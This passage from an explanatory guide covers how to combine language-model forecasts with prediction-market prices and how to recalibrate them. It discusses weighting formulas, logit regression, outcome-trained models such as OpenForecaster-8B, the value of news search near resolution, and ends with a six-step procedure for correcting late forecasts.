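When a market exists, a user can combine its price with the model's forecast:

combined forecast = price + w × (model's forecast − price)

If the price is 70%, the model's forecast is 55% and the model's weight w is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best weight depends on whether the model tends to be below the price when the price is too high, and above it when the price is too low. Suppose a model is always 10 points below the price, and the price is 2 points too high on average. The best weight is then 0.2, even though the model's average error of 8 points is four times as large as the market's.

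Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models, without access to news, on 4,974 questions. They compared the models with an outside forecast, which was a market price, a crowd forecast or a statistical estimate. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast's. Combining the model and outside forecasts still improved on the outside forecast by 3.35%.

The benefit was much smaller where many people took part. The models' total weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, but only 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the Brier score improved from 0.0601 to 0.0597, which could be due to chance. A later test on 1,173 questions also showed a gain, but its margin of error included zero.

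Stronger systems can add more to a market forecast. On heavily traded markets, giving *AIA Forecaster* a third of the weight in a combined forecast improved the score from 0.111 for the market alone to 0.106.

Averaging a model's forecast with the market price can also carry over the market's bias. Suppose political contracts priced at 80 cents pay out 87% of the time. If the model correctly forecasts 87% and gets a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is only 81.4%. If the model forecasts 78%, the combined forecast cannot exceed 80% at any weight between 0 and 1. Averaging can cancel the market's error only when the model errs in the opposite direction.

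There are two ways around this. One is to correct the price first, with a slope fitted to that market, subject and time to resolution. The other is to fit both forecasts to outcomes at once, as *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* does with two models:

logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(price) + c × logit(model's forecast)

Here b and c don't have to add up to 1. For example, if a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, a price and a forecast that are both 80% combine to 86%. The regression has to be fitted to outcomes, because fitting forecasts to market prices would reproduce the market's errors. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator has a milder form of this risk, because its human forecasts include Polymarket prices from long before resolution.

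Hiding the price from the model while it forecasts also helps. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the outside forecast, the benefit of combining it with the models' own forecasts fell by about half. The weight given to the model should also depend on the time left. Yang and colleagues found that the market overtakes models as resolution approaches, so a weight fitted to forecasts made a month ahead would probably give a model too much influence on the last day.

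### Does training on outcomes remove the need for correction?

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions, rewarding its forecasts according to a score such as the Brier score. The expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true frequency, so this should push the model towards calibration.

Dai and colleagues tested two models trained in this way. Future-as-a-label-32B is a version of Qwen3-32B, and OpenForecaster-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B.

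| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket: Brier score | ECE | Kalshi: Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |

Training improved both models on Metaculus and Polymarket, but OpenForecaster still needed correcting. Isotonic regression lowered its Brier score from 0.157 to 0.139. The larger model needed much less correction. Isotonic regression lowered its score only from 0.137 to 0.134, and Platt scaling made it slightly worse. On Kalshi, however, the larger model was less accurate and less well calibrated than the version without this training.

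*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a different task. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Each correction was fitted on one half of the data and scored on the other, so the large gains don't come from testing on the cases used for fitting.

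Training on outcomes can therefore remove most of the need for correction on familiar kinds of questions, but it may not do so on a new platform or at a new time to resolution. For example, a model trained on forecasts made weeks before resolution may still be badly calibrated in the last hour.

### Errors that need newer information

Formulas like Platt scaling change forecasts but not their order, so they can't identify which of a model's 80% forecasts are about to fail. In the earlier example of 100 favorites late in their games, the model's 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated and had an expected Brier score of 0.16. No formula that uses only those forecasts could improve the Brier score, but knowing the game scores would lower it to 0.083.

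A formula can partly correct overconfidence caused by outdated information. If 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time because circumstances have changed, a slope below 1 can lower them all to 80%, but it can't identify which candidates, for example, have been hit by a scandal. The right slope also depends on how old the information is, so a correction fitted to month-old information would make an up-to-date forecast underconfident.

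News can greatly improve forecasts made close to resolution. In *AIA Forecaster*, search improved the system's Brier score from 0.361 to 0.100 on 64 live markets that closed within days. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so a formula that moved the forecasts toward 50% could have reduced the worst errors, but it couldn't have come close to the score with search. The sample is small, and search mattered less on the older ForecastBench questions, where it improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114. The √3 correction then improved it by almost as much.

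Some late errors come from limits in the software. Murphy's system restricts the probabilities the model can submit to between 2% and 98%. This guards against disastrous mistakes, but an hour before a deadline many events are more certain than that. Once the software has changed both 98.5% and 99.9% to 98%, no later correction can separate them.

### Correcting a late forecast in practice

Someone who has a model's forecast for an event that resolves soon could proceed as follows:

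1. Check the time of the newest information the model used. If anything important has happened since, get a new forecast before adjusting the old one.
2. Ask the question about five times in separate conversations, without showing a market price, and average the answers. In the *AIA Forecaster* tests, most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five runs.
3. Ask about the opposite outcome too. In Yuan and colleagues' data, single forecasts for an event and its opposite typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs halved the gap. A large gap is a reason to look at the model's reasoning, since stretching the forecasts usually makes the gap wider.
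4. Don't apply √3 by default. Fit a slope to past forecasts from the same model and prompt, made at a similar time before the deadline and averaged in the same way. With fewer than a few hundred independent events, keep the slope close to 1.
5. If there is an active market, start from its price, corrected for any bias that is well established for that subject and time. Move away from the price only as far as the model's past record against it justifies, which in a busy market may be hardly at all.
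6. Test the correction on later questions whose deadlines have all passed, and score the late forecasts separately. A formula that improves the average over all horizons can still make the last day worse.
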